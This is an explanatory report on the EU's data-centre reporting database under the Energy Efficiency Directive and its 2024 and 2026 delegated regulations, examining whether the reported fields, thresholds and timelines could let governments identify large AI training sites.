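# The EU data-centre reporting database as a register of facilities, and whether it could identify large AI training sites

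## What the database is and what a facility register needs

The European Commission has run the European database on data centres since September 2024. Operators of EU data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW must report each year how much energy and water each site uses, along with figures on its capacity, waste heat and renewable energy. The Commission built the database to rate how sustainable data centres are. Each report also records who runs the site, which municipality it is in and how much power its equipment can draw. Anyone looking for the sites where companies train large AI models would start with the same facts. Whether they could use the database for this depends on the law behind it, the form operators fill in, and how many operators fill it in.

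### Data centres and how to size them

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers, storage devices and network equipment, together with the electrical supply and cooling they need. Some data centres serve a single company, while others rent out space or computing to many customers for uses such as payroll systems, video streaming and AI.

Nobody knows precisely how much electricity data centres use in Europe. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025), a news article on the sector, relies on estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres use 415 TWh a year worldwide, or about 1.5% of all electricity, and that they used 70 TWh in the EU in 2024, rising towards 115 TWh by 2030. The IEA attributes most of the global growth to computing on specialised chips, mainly for AI. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated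 Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.3.2024* (2024) puts EU consumption at 76.8 TWh in 2018. The two EU estimates probably count different things, or at least one is wrong, because together they would mean that consumption fell during six years of rapid building. The Commission set up mandatory reporting partly to replace such estimates.

The industry usually measures a data centre's size by power, in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts), because power and cooling limit how much equipment a building can hold. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the 2024 Regulation for short, installed IT power demand determines who must report. This is the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. "Nominal" refers to the equipment's specification, so installed demand doesn't depend on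 how busy the machines are. The regulation has a separate term, rated IT load, for the most equipment that the building's power and cooling systems could support. A new hall might have a rated load of 50 MW but only 5 MW of servers in it.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common choice for AI work since 2022, draws up to about 10 kW, so fifty such servers can reach the 500 kW threshold. The largest AI sites in the world draw hundreds of megawatts, and a few draw a gigawatt.

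Two ratios come up throughout the EU rules. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses:

PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy

A site that takes in 12 GWh a year and delivers 10 GWh to its computers has a PUE of 1.2, and the other 2 GWh goes mostly on cooling and electrical losses. In the March 2026 draft of the new rating rules, European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), officials put the European average at about 1.6 and calculated that a site moving from 1.6 to 1.2 would cut its electricity use by 25%. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) works the same way:

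WUE = water input ÷ IT energy

WUE has the same numerical value in cubic metres per megawatt-hour as in litres per kilowatt-hour. PUE and WUE both describe how well the building supports its computers. Neither depends on what the computers are doing, so a hall full of AI chips can have the same values as a hall full of mail servers.

### Training a model and running one

Training produces an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers in small steps so that the model does better on example data or set tasks. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that specialise in this kind of arithmetic) working on one job for weeks or months. The chips have to share their results after each step, so developers normally pack them close together on a very fast network.

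Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total is roughly the number of accelerators, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. A site's power figure can be used to estimate the maximum number of accelerators it can run, but not the other three terms.

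Running a finished model, or inference, puts a different load on a facility than training does. Each request needs comparatively little computation and runs on one server or a small group of servers. Many users send requests at once, and the operator can spread the requests over many sites.

The difference between training and inference sites is less clear than it used to be. In much recent training, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers, which software then scores, and producing those answers is itself inference. Developers can also divide a training run between sites. The same accelerators can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so "training site" often describes a facility's current use more than its type.

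### The legal chain

The database rests on two forms of EU law, a directive and a delegated regulation. A directive sets a result that Member States must reach through their own national laws, while a regulation applies directly to the companies and people it covers. A delegated regulation is one that the Commission writes under a power that the European Parliament and the Council (where the Member State governments sit) gave it in an earlier law. The Commission can use this power only for the purpose named in that law, and only to fill in or adjust the law's non-essential parts. Parliament or the Council can block the delegated regulation by objecting within a set period, in this case two months.

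The scrutiny can be light. In a note on an unrelated delegated regulation, the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded that a working party examined the text at a meeting in March 2026 and saw no need to object or ask for more time. The note then invited the Member States' permanent representatives to recommend that the Council confirm it would not object. Even so, the regulation could take effect only after the two-month objection period ended, and only if Parliament did not object either.

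Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, covers data centres of at least 500 kW. In the final text from the Council of the European Union, it says Member States must require their owners and operators to publish the information listed in Annex VII every year, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. It also requires the Commission to set up a European database, open to the public "on an aggregated level". DatacenterDynamics' *European Energy Efficiency Directive published with mandatory data center reporting* (2023) summarised the Annex VII information as floor area, installed power, data volumes, energy consumption, PUE, temperature set points, waste heat, water and renewable energy. Article 33(3) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts establishing a common EU scheme for rating the sustainability of data centres.

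The Commission has used that power twice. With the 2024 Regulation it set what operators report, how they measure it and which totals the public can see. Because this was a regulation, it took effect without national legislation. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) noted that a month before the first deadline, most Member States had not yet written the Directive into national law, but operators still had to report.

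The second use is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It creates a public label for each data centre and amends the 2024 Regulation, including the clause that keeps individual reports confidential.

The main dates run as follows.

- 20 September 2023: The Directive appeared in the Official Journal, a week after its signature and six months after negotiators reached an informal deal, according to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791 on energy efficiency and amending Regulation (EU) 2023/955 (recast)* (2023). It came into force on 10 October, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Energy efficiency now a first principle under EU directive* (2023) reported.
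- 14 March 2024: The Commission adopted the 2024 Regulation. Publication followed on 17 May, after the period for objections.
- 15 September 2024: Operators' first reports fell due, four months later than the date in the Directive. The deadline since then has been 15 May each year.
- July 2025: The European Commission published an analysis of the first year's data. A second study, on how to design a rating scheme, came out in October.
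- 26 March 2026: The Commission opened a draft of the rating regulation for four weeks of public feedback.
- 3 June 2026: The Commission sent the Council its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, with an impact assessment, European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026).
- 2 July 2026: A revised draft of the rating regulation followed, with changes that Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes in detail.
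- 21 September 2026: The Commission published the rating regulation and opened a consultation on minimum performance standards. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives 14 December as the closing date, with a legislative proposal to follow in the second quarter of 2027.

The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) describes the Commission as proposing the scheme in September, and Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* describes it as approving the scheme, but both articles cover the same event. The Commission had finished its own work on the text, and Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. Counted from 21 September, that period ended on 21 November 2026. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

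### What the database is for

The recitals of the 2024 Regulation, which set out the reasons for it, give two purposes for the reports. The first is to collect the data needed for a sustainability rating: how efficiently a data centre uses energy, how much of that energy is renewable, what happens to its waste heat, and how well it manages cooling and water. The second is to support "transparent and evidence-based planning and decision making" by the Member States and the European Commission. In its March 2026 draft, the Commission added practical uses, including helping buyers of digital services choose greener suppliers and contributing data to the EU's official energy statistics.

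No provision of the 2024 Regulation mentions artificial intelligence or the aim of finding out where developers train it. The accompanying memorandum mentions AI once, listing it with streaming, cloud gaming, blockchain and virtual reality as a reason why electricity demand might exceed the forecasts. By 2026 officials were describing AI as one of the main drivers of growth in the sector, but in both cases their concern was electricity.

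Adding a question about AI training to the form would probably require a sustainability reason or new legislation, because the power in Article 33(3) is for rating sustainability. The phrase "planning and decision making" is loose, and a government could argue that it covers AI policy, but the phrase appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law without creating powers of its own.

### Why governments might want a list of AI training sites

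Interest in identifying large AI training sites comes from research on AI governance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can regulate AI more effectively through computing power than through data or algorithms. They reasoned that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, chips can be counted, people can be denied access to them, and only a few companies make them.

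Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must notify the Commission. The regulator relies heavily on the developer's own account, which it could check against an independent list of facilities big enough for a training run of that size.

Security is another reason. A site that holds the weights of a leading model (the numbers that training produced) is a target for theft or sabotage, and a government can hardly help protect a site it does not know about. In an emergency, officials would need to know whom to call. If states agreed to limit AI development, they would also need a way to verify compliance. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent, since states declare their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency and inspectors work from the declarations.

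Any scheme that involves visiting, protecting or counting sites needs a register of them. Some fair objections bear on how much the register would achieve and who should hold it. A list of sensitive sites is itself worth stealing. Developers can rent capacity abroad, or spread their work over smaller sites that attract less attention. Records of chip sales, or reports from cloud companies about their biggest customers, might reveal more than a list of buildings.

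### Seven tests of a facility register

A facility register lists each site's identity, location, operator and capacity, and is complete and current enough to rely on. This definition gives seven tests for whether a register could be used to find AI training sites.

| Test | Question | What a good register would have |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which facility is this, and who is responsible for it? | A stable name or number, the legal names of owner and operator, and a way to link buildings on one campus |
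| Location | Where is it? | An address or coordinates that would get an inspector to the gate |
| Capacity | How much computing can it support? | A power figure for the individual site, ideally with the number and type of accelerators |
| Use | What is the computing for, and who controls it? | Enough to tell AI training from other work, and the name of any customer with a large share of the equipment |
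| Completeness | Are all the relevant sites on the list? | A known reporting rate, few exemptions, and checks against outside records such as grid connections |
| Currency | How old is the information? | Updates within weeks or months of a major change |
| Access | Who can see an entry, and for what purpose? | A legal right for the body that needs the entry to obtain it and act on it |

A register that doesn't record what sites are used for can still narrow a search, because there are few enough very large sites for officials to ask about each one. Missing sites are harder to work around, since one of them may be the site that matters. The register also needs frequent updates to be useful for tracking AI training. Reports to the European database cover the previous calendar year, so equipment installed in January 2026 first appears in a report due in May 2027, when a training run of several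 months could be long over.

Different users need different kinds of access to a register. A register that is closed to the public can still serve a regulator with legal access to it. Researchers and journalists would need published entries. An AI authority would need permission to use records that operators submitted for another purpose. An energy ministry that already holds the records may have no mandate to use them to look for AI sites.

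## Who must report and how a report reaches the database

Article 12 of the Directive covers both owners and operators of data centres, but the European Commission's 2024 Regulation requires the operator to report. The way the regulation treats power, operators and sites determines how large a site appears in the database and under whose name.

### The 500 kW threshold

Because the threshold counts only installed equipment, a half-empty hall can stay below it. Suppose a hall has a rated IT load of 900 kW, meaning it has power and cooling for that much equipment, but tenants have installed servers whose specifications add up to 450 kW. Its installed IT power demand is 450 kW, so the operator doesn't have to report. If a tenant then adds five eight-GPU servers at 10 kW each, installed demand reaches the 500 kW threshold and the operator must report. The regulation doesn't specify when in the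 year operators should check whether they meet the threshold.

The operator of a rented-out hall may not know the nominal power of its tenants' servers. Annex II of the regulation therefore lets operators who cannot determine the installed demand report the rated load instead, as long as they indicate which measure they used. Article 1, which sets the reporting threshold, mentions only installed demand, so it is unclear whether an operator who knows only the rated load should use it for the threshold too. Large sites exceed the threshold on either measure, but the choice can still double the reported figure. For example, a half-empty 80 MW hall can appear as 40 MW or 80 MW.

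If the power figure changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. The natural reading is that the weights are lengths of time. A site that had 4 MW of equipment for nine months and 40 MW for the last three would then report:

(9 × 4 + 3 × 40) ÷ 12 = 13 MW

That is about a third of what the site had at the end of December. AI sites often grow in large steps, so this averaging probably understates them more than it does ordinary data centres.

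Member States can require more data centres to report by lowering the 500 kW threshold, but they may not raise it, according to the *Energy Efficiency Directive Knowledge Hub*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). EUDCA's *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) gives the example of Germany, which has a lower threshold and applies it to a site's net connected power instead of its installed equipment. The half-empty hall above could therefore fall under the German rules but not the European ones.

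These differences matter mostly for small sites. Fifty servers with eight GPUs each, or 400 accelerators in total, are enough to reach 500 kW, so a site that can train one of the largest models is far above any version of the threshold.

### Who counts as the operator

The 2024 Regulation defines three types of data centre, and the operator reports the type that matches the site's main operation. An enterprise data centre serves only the IT needs of the company that runs it. In a colocation data centre, customers install and manage their own equipment, and the operator sells them space, security, network access, power and cooling. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator also supplies the equipment, and customers run their services on it, as in most cloud computing. An operator that offers both colocation and co-hosting in one building must indicate this.

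Large AI projects often involve several companies in one building. A landlord may own the building, a cloud company may own the accelerators, and an AI developer may rent them to train a model. The company that manages the data centre as a whole must report, and which company that is depends on their contracts.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Type of data centre | Does the report name the AI developer? |
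|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord runs the building. The cloud company installs its own servers there and rents them to the AI developer. | Landlord | Colocation | No |
| The landlord runs the building. The AI developer installs its own servers there. | Landlord | Colocation | No |
| The cloud company leases the building, runs it, and rents out its servers to the AI developer. | Cloud company | Co-hosting | No |
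| The AI developer runs the building and the servers for its own use. | AI developer | Enterprise | Yes, as operator |

The same training run could use the same chips under all four arrangements, but the developer's name would appear in the report only under the last. The report lists the data centre's owner as well as its operator, so the landlord would still appear in the third case. It has no field for customers, however much of the equipment they use.

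The reported type of a data centre is a weak clue to who is training which models there. A cloud company that trains its own models in a building it mainly rents out would report the building as co-hosting. An AI developer that runs its own building might report it as an enterprise data centre, but the sole purpose of such a site must be to serve the enterprise's own IT needs, and it is debatable whether those include answering millions of paying users.

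Landlords may know little about the computing in their buildings. They can ask tenants for figures, and the 2024 Regulation suggests using an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism" to do so. Inside Energy & Environment (2024) described the anonymity as a way to protect confidentiality and prevent anti-competitive behaviour. EU law does not require tenants to answer, as EUDCA points out, although national law or their contracts may. Under the first arrangement, an official trying to identify an AI developer would have to ask the landlord for the name of the cloud company, and then ask the cloud company for the names of its customers.

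### One site or several

Under recital 6 of the 2024 Regulation, an operator sends one set of figures for a whole data centre, whether it is a single structure or a group of structures. Data centres in different physical locations need separate sets, even within one country. Under recital 7, operators also report each data centre on a campus separately, where a campus is a facility that houses more than one data centre.

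An AI campus might have four buildings of 60 MW each, on a shared network that lets all four work on one training run. If a single operator treats the buildings as a group of structures, the database has one entry of 240 MW. If the operator treats them as four data centres on a campus, it has four entries of 60 MW. The recitals don't settle which is right, because they define a campus by the number of data centres on it without explaining when a building counts as a separate data centre. If two companies run two buildings each, there will be at least two entries.

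Someone with access to the records could add up the entries for a campus if they knew which ones belonged to it. Each data centre has a unique identifier, the ReferenceID, which stays the same when the name of the site or its operator changes. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024) proposes a format such as LU-0001-001, in which the letters stand for the country (here Luxembourg), the middle digits for the operator and the last digits for the data centre. Buildings on a campus would share all but the last digits if they had the same operator, but only the country code if they had different operators. Nothing in the format marks a campus. Member States can also choose their own format or let operators make up identifiers.

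Splitting a site could in principle keep it out of the database, since ten separate data centres of 450 kW would each be under the threshold. This would be an awkward way to hide a training cluster, because its chips need to be close together. A more realistic complication is a training run divided between distant sites. If the sites were in Germany and France, each national authority would have access only to the data centres on its own territory, but the Commission could see both.

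### From the operator to the Commission

Where a Member State has set up a national reporting scheme, operators submit their figures for the previous calendar year through it, and the national authority passes the data to the European database. Elsewhere, operators enter the data directly in the European database through a Commission platform called reportENER. Austria and Germany were early examples of countries with their own schemes, according to Inside Energy & Environment. A national scheme can require more information than the European one and can have a deadline earlier than the European date of 15 May. Germany's deadline is 31 March, according to EUDCA.

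In its 2024 guidance, the European Commission described the direct route as follows.

1. The national authority finds out which operators have to report and adds them to a list on the platform.
2. The operator requests an account, selects its own name from the list, and waits for the authority to approve the request. It needs one account for each country in which it has data centres, and can use that account for all its sites there.
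3. The operator fills in the form for each data centre, either by hand or by uploading a file with the figures for many sites at once. It can edit its entries while reporting is open, and it doesn't have to press a final button.
4. The national authority submits the whole country's data together. This freezes the entries so that officials can check them.
5. If the data need corrections or additions, the authority or the Commission can reopen reporting for the country. Operators can ask for this too.
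6. The Commission closes reporting for the year.

Under a national scheme, the authority uploads the data in step 3. The European Commission issued a newer user manual and reporter guide in September 2025, so details of the procedure may have changed.

Before an operator can choose its name from the list, a national official has to learn that it exists and add it. The Commission's guidance tells authorities and operators to talk to each other before the operator applies, which works well for companies that want to comply. An operator that stays silent may never get onto the list unless the authority finds it through other records, such as building permits or grid connections. It is still legally required to report, but national law determines the penalties.

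According to the 2024 guidance, the Commission's coordinator can view every data centre's record in every country while reporting is still open, before the country makes its submission. National coordinators can do the same for their own country.

The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the new rating rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), asks Member States to indicate by 15 August each year whether reporting on their territory is complete. They would have three months after the operators' deadline to carry out what the draft calls "market surveillance". The database would also check figures automatically as operators enter them and warn of likely errors. National schemes would have to run the same checks before passing data on.

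### How long a new site takes to appear

The operator of a new data centre reports only on the part of the year in which the centre operated, and states that period. The operator must still wait until the calendar year ends before reporting. The dates for a site that opens on 1 January 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Event | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The site opens | 0 |
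| 31 December 2026 | The first reporting year ends | 364 |
| 31 March 2027 | German operators' deadline for reporting to their national authority | 454 |
| 15 May 2027 | Deadline for the European database | 499 |
| 15 August 2027 | National authorities finish their checks, on the draft timetable | 591 |

The site can therefore run for more than sixteen months before its first report is due, and for more than nineteen before the national authority must finish checking that report. An operator could report earlier, since reporting for the year can open as soon as a Member State or an operator starts entering data. But the operator can't send a full year's figures until the year ends, so even a prompt report would arrive about twelve months after the site starts running.

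Sites that open later in the year have a shorter wait. The longest delay between opening and an on-time report is the number of days left in the year plus 135, or 136 if the following year is a leap year. A site that opens on 31 December 2026 must report within four and a half months. If openings were spread evenly over the year, the longest delay would average a little over ten months.

An entry also goes out of date between reports. On 14 May 2028, the latest compulsory figures for the site would still be those for 2026. If the operator had tripled its equipment in January 2027, the database might not show this until 15 May 2028. The next report would still list the same data centre with the same opening date, and the expansion would appear only in the power and energy figures. How much such delays would hamper a search for training runs depends on how long the runs last and how long the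 equipment stays in place.

### Exempt sites and early entries

Article 12(2) of the Directive exempts from reporting data centres "used for" defence and civil protection, and those "providing their services exclusively with the final aim of" serving these purposes. Read literally, "exclusively" limits only the second group, so a commercial data centre with one military tenant might argue that it belongs in the first. EUDCA reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering only sites whose sole function is defence or civil protection. This reading is more sensible, because if partial use were enough, a single army server could exempt a whole building and the word "exclusively" would be pointless.

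The European Commission's March 2026 draft kept the awkward phrase but added that the exemption covers sites supporting the defence and civil protection "of a Member State", wherever in the EU the site is. A data centre in Poland that served only the Finnish armed forces would qualify. One that served only the armed forces of a non-EU country would have a weaker case, unless its work also supported a Member State's defence. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*, a news report on the July draft, describes the exemption as covering sites that work exclusively for defence or civil protection, which fits the narrow reading.

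On that reading, a defence ministry's own AI cluster would be missing from the database, but a company that trained models for both the ministry and commercial customers in one building would have to report that building. The March draft has no procedure for claiming the exemption, so an official who found a large site with no entry could not tell from the database whether its operator was exempt or had failed to report.

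Trade secrecy is a more doubtful reason for not reporting. In its 2024 guide, EUDCA treats information protected by trade-secret law as exempt from reporting, and suggests that Member States could extend this category. In recital 12 of the 2024 Regulation, the European Commission treats secrecy only as a reason not to publish the information. The Commission's position looks stronger, because the article requiring operators to report has no exception for trade secrets. EUDCA also accepts in its guide that Member States cannot reduce the information the regulation requires. An operator could therefore hardly refuse to give the Commission a site's power figure because its customer's AI plans were secret.

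Under the March draft, an operator can also voluntarily report a data centre that has not yet opened or one below 500 kW. For an unopened site, it gives the figures it expects the site to reach after two calendar years of operation. Under the European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the operator enters "DESIGN" in place of the opening date. Once the site is running, the operator must report actual figures from the first year onwards. According to Linklaters, the July draft still allows reporting for sites at the design stage or under construction, but Agence Europe reports that the figures would now be those for the first year of operation.

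Voluntarily submitting design figures is the only way for a site to enter the database before it opens. A data centre due to open in January 2028 could submit its figures by 15 May 2027, about eight months before opening. Its first compulsory report would be due in May 2029. Linklaters expects the label to help developers get green finance and win public contracts, so commercial developers may see a benefit in joining early. A developer that does not want to disclose a large training site can leave it out until the compulsory report.

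## What a report contains and what it leaves out about computing

Operators fill in the same form whether their computers handle email or train AI models. Annex I of the European Commission's 2024 Regulation lists descriptive information about the site, and Annex II lists 24 indicators that operators measure or estimate. Eighteen cover power, floor area, energy, water, heat and renewables. Four cover data traffic, and only two cover servers and storage equipment.

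### The fields on the form

| Group | What the operator reports | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name of the site; names and contact details of its owner and operator; municipality code; type of data centre; one structure or a group; month and year of opening | None |
| Redundancy | Level of spare electrical and cooling equipment | Codes such as N+1 |
| Power and area | Installed IT power demand (or rated IT load); total floor area; computer-room floor area | kW, m² |
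| Energy | Total energy use; the part from back-up generators; energy use of IT equipment; services to the electricity grid; battery capacity offered to the grid | kWh, kW |
| Water | Total water input; drinking-water input | m³ |
| Heat and cooling | Waste heat reused; its average temperature; target temperature of the air entering the equipment; refrigerants; cooling degree days | kWh, °C, degree-days |
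| Renewables | Total renewable energy, and the amounts from certificates, purchase agreements and on-site generation | kWh |
| Servers and storage | Server capacity; storage capacity | Benchmark score, petabytes |
| Data traffic | Incoming and outgoing bandwidth; data received and sent during the year | Gigabytes per second, exabytes |

The identity fields are the most useful part of the form for a facility register. The location is a Local Administrative Unit (LAU) code, which usually stands for a municipality. An official could get the street address from the operator, whose contact details are on the form. The operator states whether the entry covers one structure or a group of structures, but not how many buildings the group has. The opening date is the month when the site started providing IT services.

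Redundancy is spare equipment that can take over when something fails. If a hall needs four cooling units, four units count as N, five as N+1 and eight as 2N. Operators report separate redundancy levels for the electrical supply, for cooling by room, and for cooling by rack (the cabinet that holds the servers).

When a data centre is in a building with another main purpose, such as an office block, the floor-area figures cover only the data centre's part. Dividing installed power by computer-room area gives the power density, which is one possible clue to AI use.

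Operators measure total energy where it enters the site and IT energy further along the supply. Electricity normally passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the equipment running during a power cut, and then through power distribution units (PDUs) to the racks. A diagram in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) shows three categories of IT energy measurement, taken at successive points from the UPS to the equipment. Category 1, at the UPS, is the standard method. Sites without a UPS can measure at the PDU or at another point they specify. A reading at the UPS includes energy lost on the way to the racks, so it is slightly higher than a reading at the racks would be.

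Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. Annex II doesn't require them to keep the readings, so a regulator might not find a detailed power history for an old site.

The report includes heat fields mainly because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that nearby buildings could use. Reusing about half of the waste heat from European data centres would meet the heating demand of some 4 million households, according to The Brussels Times. Cooling degree days measure how hot the local weather was relative to a base temperature of 21°C, and help explain why a site in Seville needs more cooling than one in Stockholm.

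The traffic fields cover the amount of data that entered and left the computer rooms, as distinct from bandwidth, which is the capacity of the connections. A connection of 100 gigabytes per second, used at full capacity all year, would carry about 3.2 exabytes. Operators can take these figures from their own measurements, their customers or telecommunications companies.

In the first reporting round, operators could leave out most of the energy, water, heat and renewables figures if they explained the technical reasons, but they still had to give installed power and floor area. For two rounds, colocation operators could also submit partial server and storage figures if they estimated how much of the floor area the figures covered.

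### The four ratios, worked for one site

Annex III sets out four ratios that use the reported figures. Besides PUE and WUE, they include the energy reuse factor (ERF) and the renewable energy factor (REF):

ERF = waste heat reused ÷ total energy

REF = renewable energy ÷ total energy

A hypothetical site has 20 MW of installed IT power. It uses 168 GWh over the year, including 140 GWh for its IT equipment. It takes in 56,000 m³ of water and supplies 42 GWh of heat to a district heating network. Its operator counts 126 GWh of the site's energy as renewable.

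| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 168 GWh ÷ 140 GWh | 1.2 |
| WUE | 56,000 m³ ÷ 140,000 MWh | 0.4 m³/MWh |
| ERF | 42 GWh ÷ 168 GWh | 0.25 |
| REF | 126 GWh ÷ 168 GWh | 0.75 |

Only heat that leaves the data centre and replaces energy needed elsewhere counts towards the ERF. The renewable total can include energy from the site's own solar panels, purchase agreements with generators, and guarantees of origin, which are certificates that someone produced a given amount of renewable energy. If 84 of the 126 GWh came from certificates, they would account for two-thirds of the site's renewable score.

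Improving one ratio can worsen another. If the operator switched to a cooling system that uses less electricity but evaporates more water, total energy might fall to 161 GWh and water input might rise to 140,000 m³. PUE would then improve to 1.15, while WUE would worsen from 0.4 to 1.0. The *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, gives such links between energy, water and heat reuse as one reason for opposing minimum performance standards at this stage.

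If the operator replaced every server with one that did twice the work on the same electricity, all four ratios would stay the same.

### What the server-capacity indicator measures

Server capacity is the only field that describes how much computing a site's processors can do. The operator calculates it by adding up the SERT active-state performance scores of the servers that the indicator covers. SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, is a benchmark from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, an industry body. It runs small test programs on a server at several load levels and measures how much work the server does and how much power it draws. The EU's ecodesign rules for servers and storage products, Regulation (EU) 2019/424, rely on the results.

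SERT is a poor measure of AI equipment. It tests a server's central processors (CPUs), memory and storage drives, and the version behind the 2019 rules has no tests that run on accelerators such as GPUs. CPU tests make up 65% of the overall efficiency score, memory tests 30% and storage tests 5%. A server with eight GPUs does almost all its AI calculations on the GPUs, while its CPUs mainly prepare data and manage the work.

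A server with accelerators can still fall under the ecodesign rules. As adopted in 2019, the rules exclude machines with more than four CPU sockets, but a typical eight-GPU server has two. The rules exempt both servers with built-in accelerators and high-performance computing servers, whose definition mentions deep learning, from the limits on idle power and the minimum efficiency requirements. An AI server can therefore count as a server in the European database even though the SERT-based efficiency limits don't apply to it.

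If an operator has no declared score for its exact server, Annex II of the European Commission's 2024 Regulation allows it to interpolate from a configuration that the manufacturer has declared, ask the manufacturer for a value, look up the CPU's part number in a table, or estimate the score from a large set of measurements. If no recognised calculation method exists, the operator uses the declared configuration closest to its own server. The part-number method gives two servers with the same CPUs the same score, even if one has eight GPUs and the other has none.

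An AI cluster would therefore most likely report roughly the combined score of its CPUs, memory and drives. Suppose that a server with two particular CPUs scores 100 (an invented number). A 20 MW hall of eight-GPU servers at 10 kW each, ignoring network and storage equipment, holds 2,000 servers and 16,000 GPUs. Its reported server capacity would be:

2,000 × 100 = 200,000

A 20 MW hall of ordinary servers with the same CPUs, at 0.8 kW each, holds 25,000 servers:

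25,000 × 100 = 2,500,000

The AI hall would appear to have less than a tenth of the other hall's computing capacity, though its arithmetic capacity for AI would be many times greater. The operator could replace all 16,000 GPUs with faster ones without changing the reported score. A score that is unusually low for a site's power might suggest AI use, but it can't be converted into FLOP per second.

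Annex II allows "SERT active state performance or equivalent", which might let an operator use a benchmark that does test accelerators. The regulation doesn't name one or explain how to convert its results to the SERT scale. If some AI sites used another benchmark and others used SERT's CPU score, adding their figures together would be meaningless.

The indicator can also leave out many older servers. Operators must count new servers installed after the regulation came into force on 6 June 2024, but counting older ones is optional. An AI cluster installed in 2023 can therefore have a reported server capacity of zero even though the power figure includes all of it. This gap will shrink as operators replace old machines, and a site built since June 2024 will have older servers only if its operator moved them from elsewhere. It is less clear whether operators must count an old server fitted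 with new accelerators. They must recalculate an upgraded server's score if a recognised method exists, but the server may not qualify as new.

Operators must estimate what share of the computer-room floor the capacity figure covers. Floor area is a weak measure of coverage because AI racks can use many times more power than ordinary racks of the same size. A figure that covers 90% of the floor could still miss most of a site's AI equipment. Colocation operators can extrapolate from a sample if it represents at least 90% of the installed power of the new servers. This power-based threshold is a better safeguard.

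Installed power and server capacity also cover different periods. Installed power is an average over the year, while server capacity is measured on 31 December. A site that grew from 4 MW to 40 MW in October would report 13 MW of installed power, but its server capacity would cover the full 40 MW site. The regulation sets the measurement date as 31 December "of the reporting year", but elsewhere it uses that term to mean the year in which the operator submits the report. Read literally, the rule would require a report due in May 2027 to describe the equipment in place in December 2027. The Commission presumably meant the end of the year that the report covers.

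Storage capacity is the total capacity, in petabytes, of the drives in the site's storage equipment, with the same June 2024 starting date. Drives inside GPU servers probably don't count, because the field covers storage equipment as a separate class of product.

### Information with no field

The form has no field for the following facts about a site's computing.

| Missing information | Closest existing field | Why it isn't enough |
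|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators | Installed IT power demand | The same power can supply very different chips |
| Customers and their shares of the equipment | Operator and type of data centre | A landlord or cloud company can have one customer or thousands |
| What the computers are doing | Type of data centre | The types describe business arrangements, not AI training, inference or other work |
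| The network linking the servers | Data traffic | The traffic fields cover only data that enters or leaves the computer rooms |
| Power use by hour | IT energy for the year | An annual total doesn't show when the equipment was busy |

The type of chip can greatly change an estimate of computing capacity. An eight-GPU server from Nvidia's 2020 A100 generation uses up to 6.5 kW, according to the company's specifications, so 20 MW could supply about 24,600 of the chips. At 312 trillion operations per second each, in a number format common in AI training, they would have a combined peak of about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The 16,000 H100s in the earlier example, at about 989 trillion operations per second each, would reach 1.6 × 10¹⁹. The two halls would have the same reported power, but the H100 hall would have about twice the peak computing capacity, and newer chips widen the range further.

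An operator could connect those 16,000 GPUs as a single training cluster, or run them as 2,000 separate servers that answer users' requests. The separate servers need less network equipment, but the difference in installed power could be small. Data passing between GPUs in the same computer room doesn't appear in the traffic fields.

Annual energy does give an average load. The invented site's 140 GWh of IT energy, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is 16 MW, or 80% of its installed power. But the site could have drawn a steady 16 MW all year, or 20 MW for 292 days and nothing for the other 73. Hourly power readings would distinguish the two patterns. They might also show when a long training run began and ended, although they would not identify the model or the customer.

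The report also has no field for the share of heat removed by liquid cooling, which many recent AI servers depend on. The reported temperature of the cooling fluid is only indirect evidence of that share.

### Changes to the form in the 2026 drafts

The Commission proposed several changes to the form in its March and July 2026 drafts of the rating regulation. The drafts differ, and only the text the Commission published in September can bind operators, so a proposed change may not apply as drafted.

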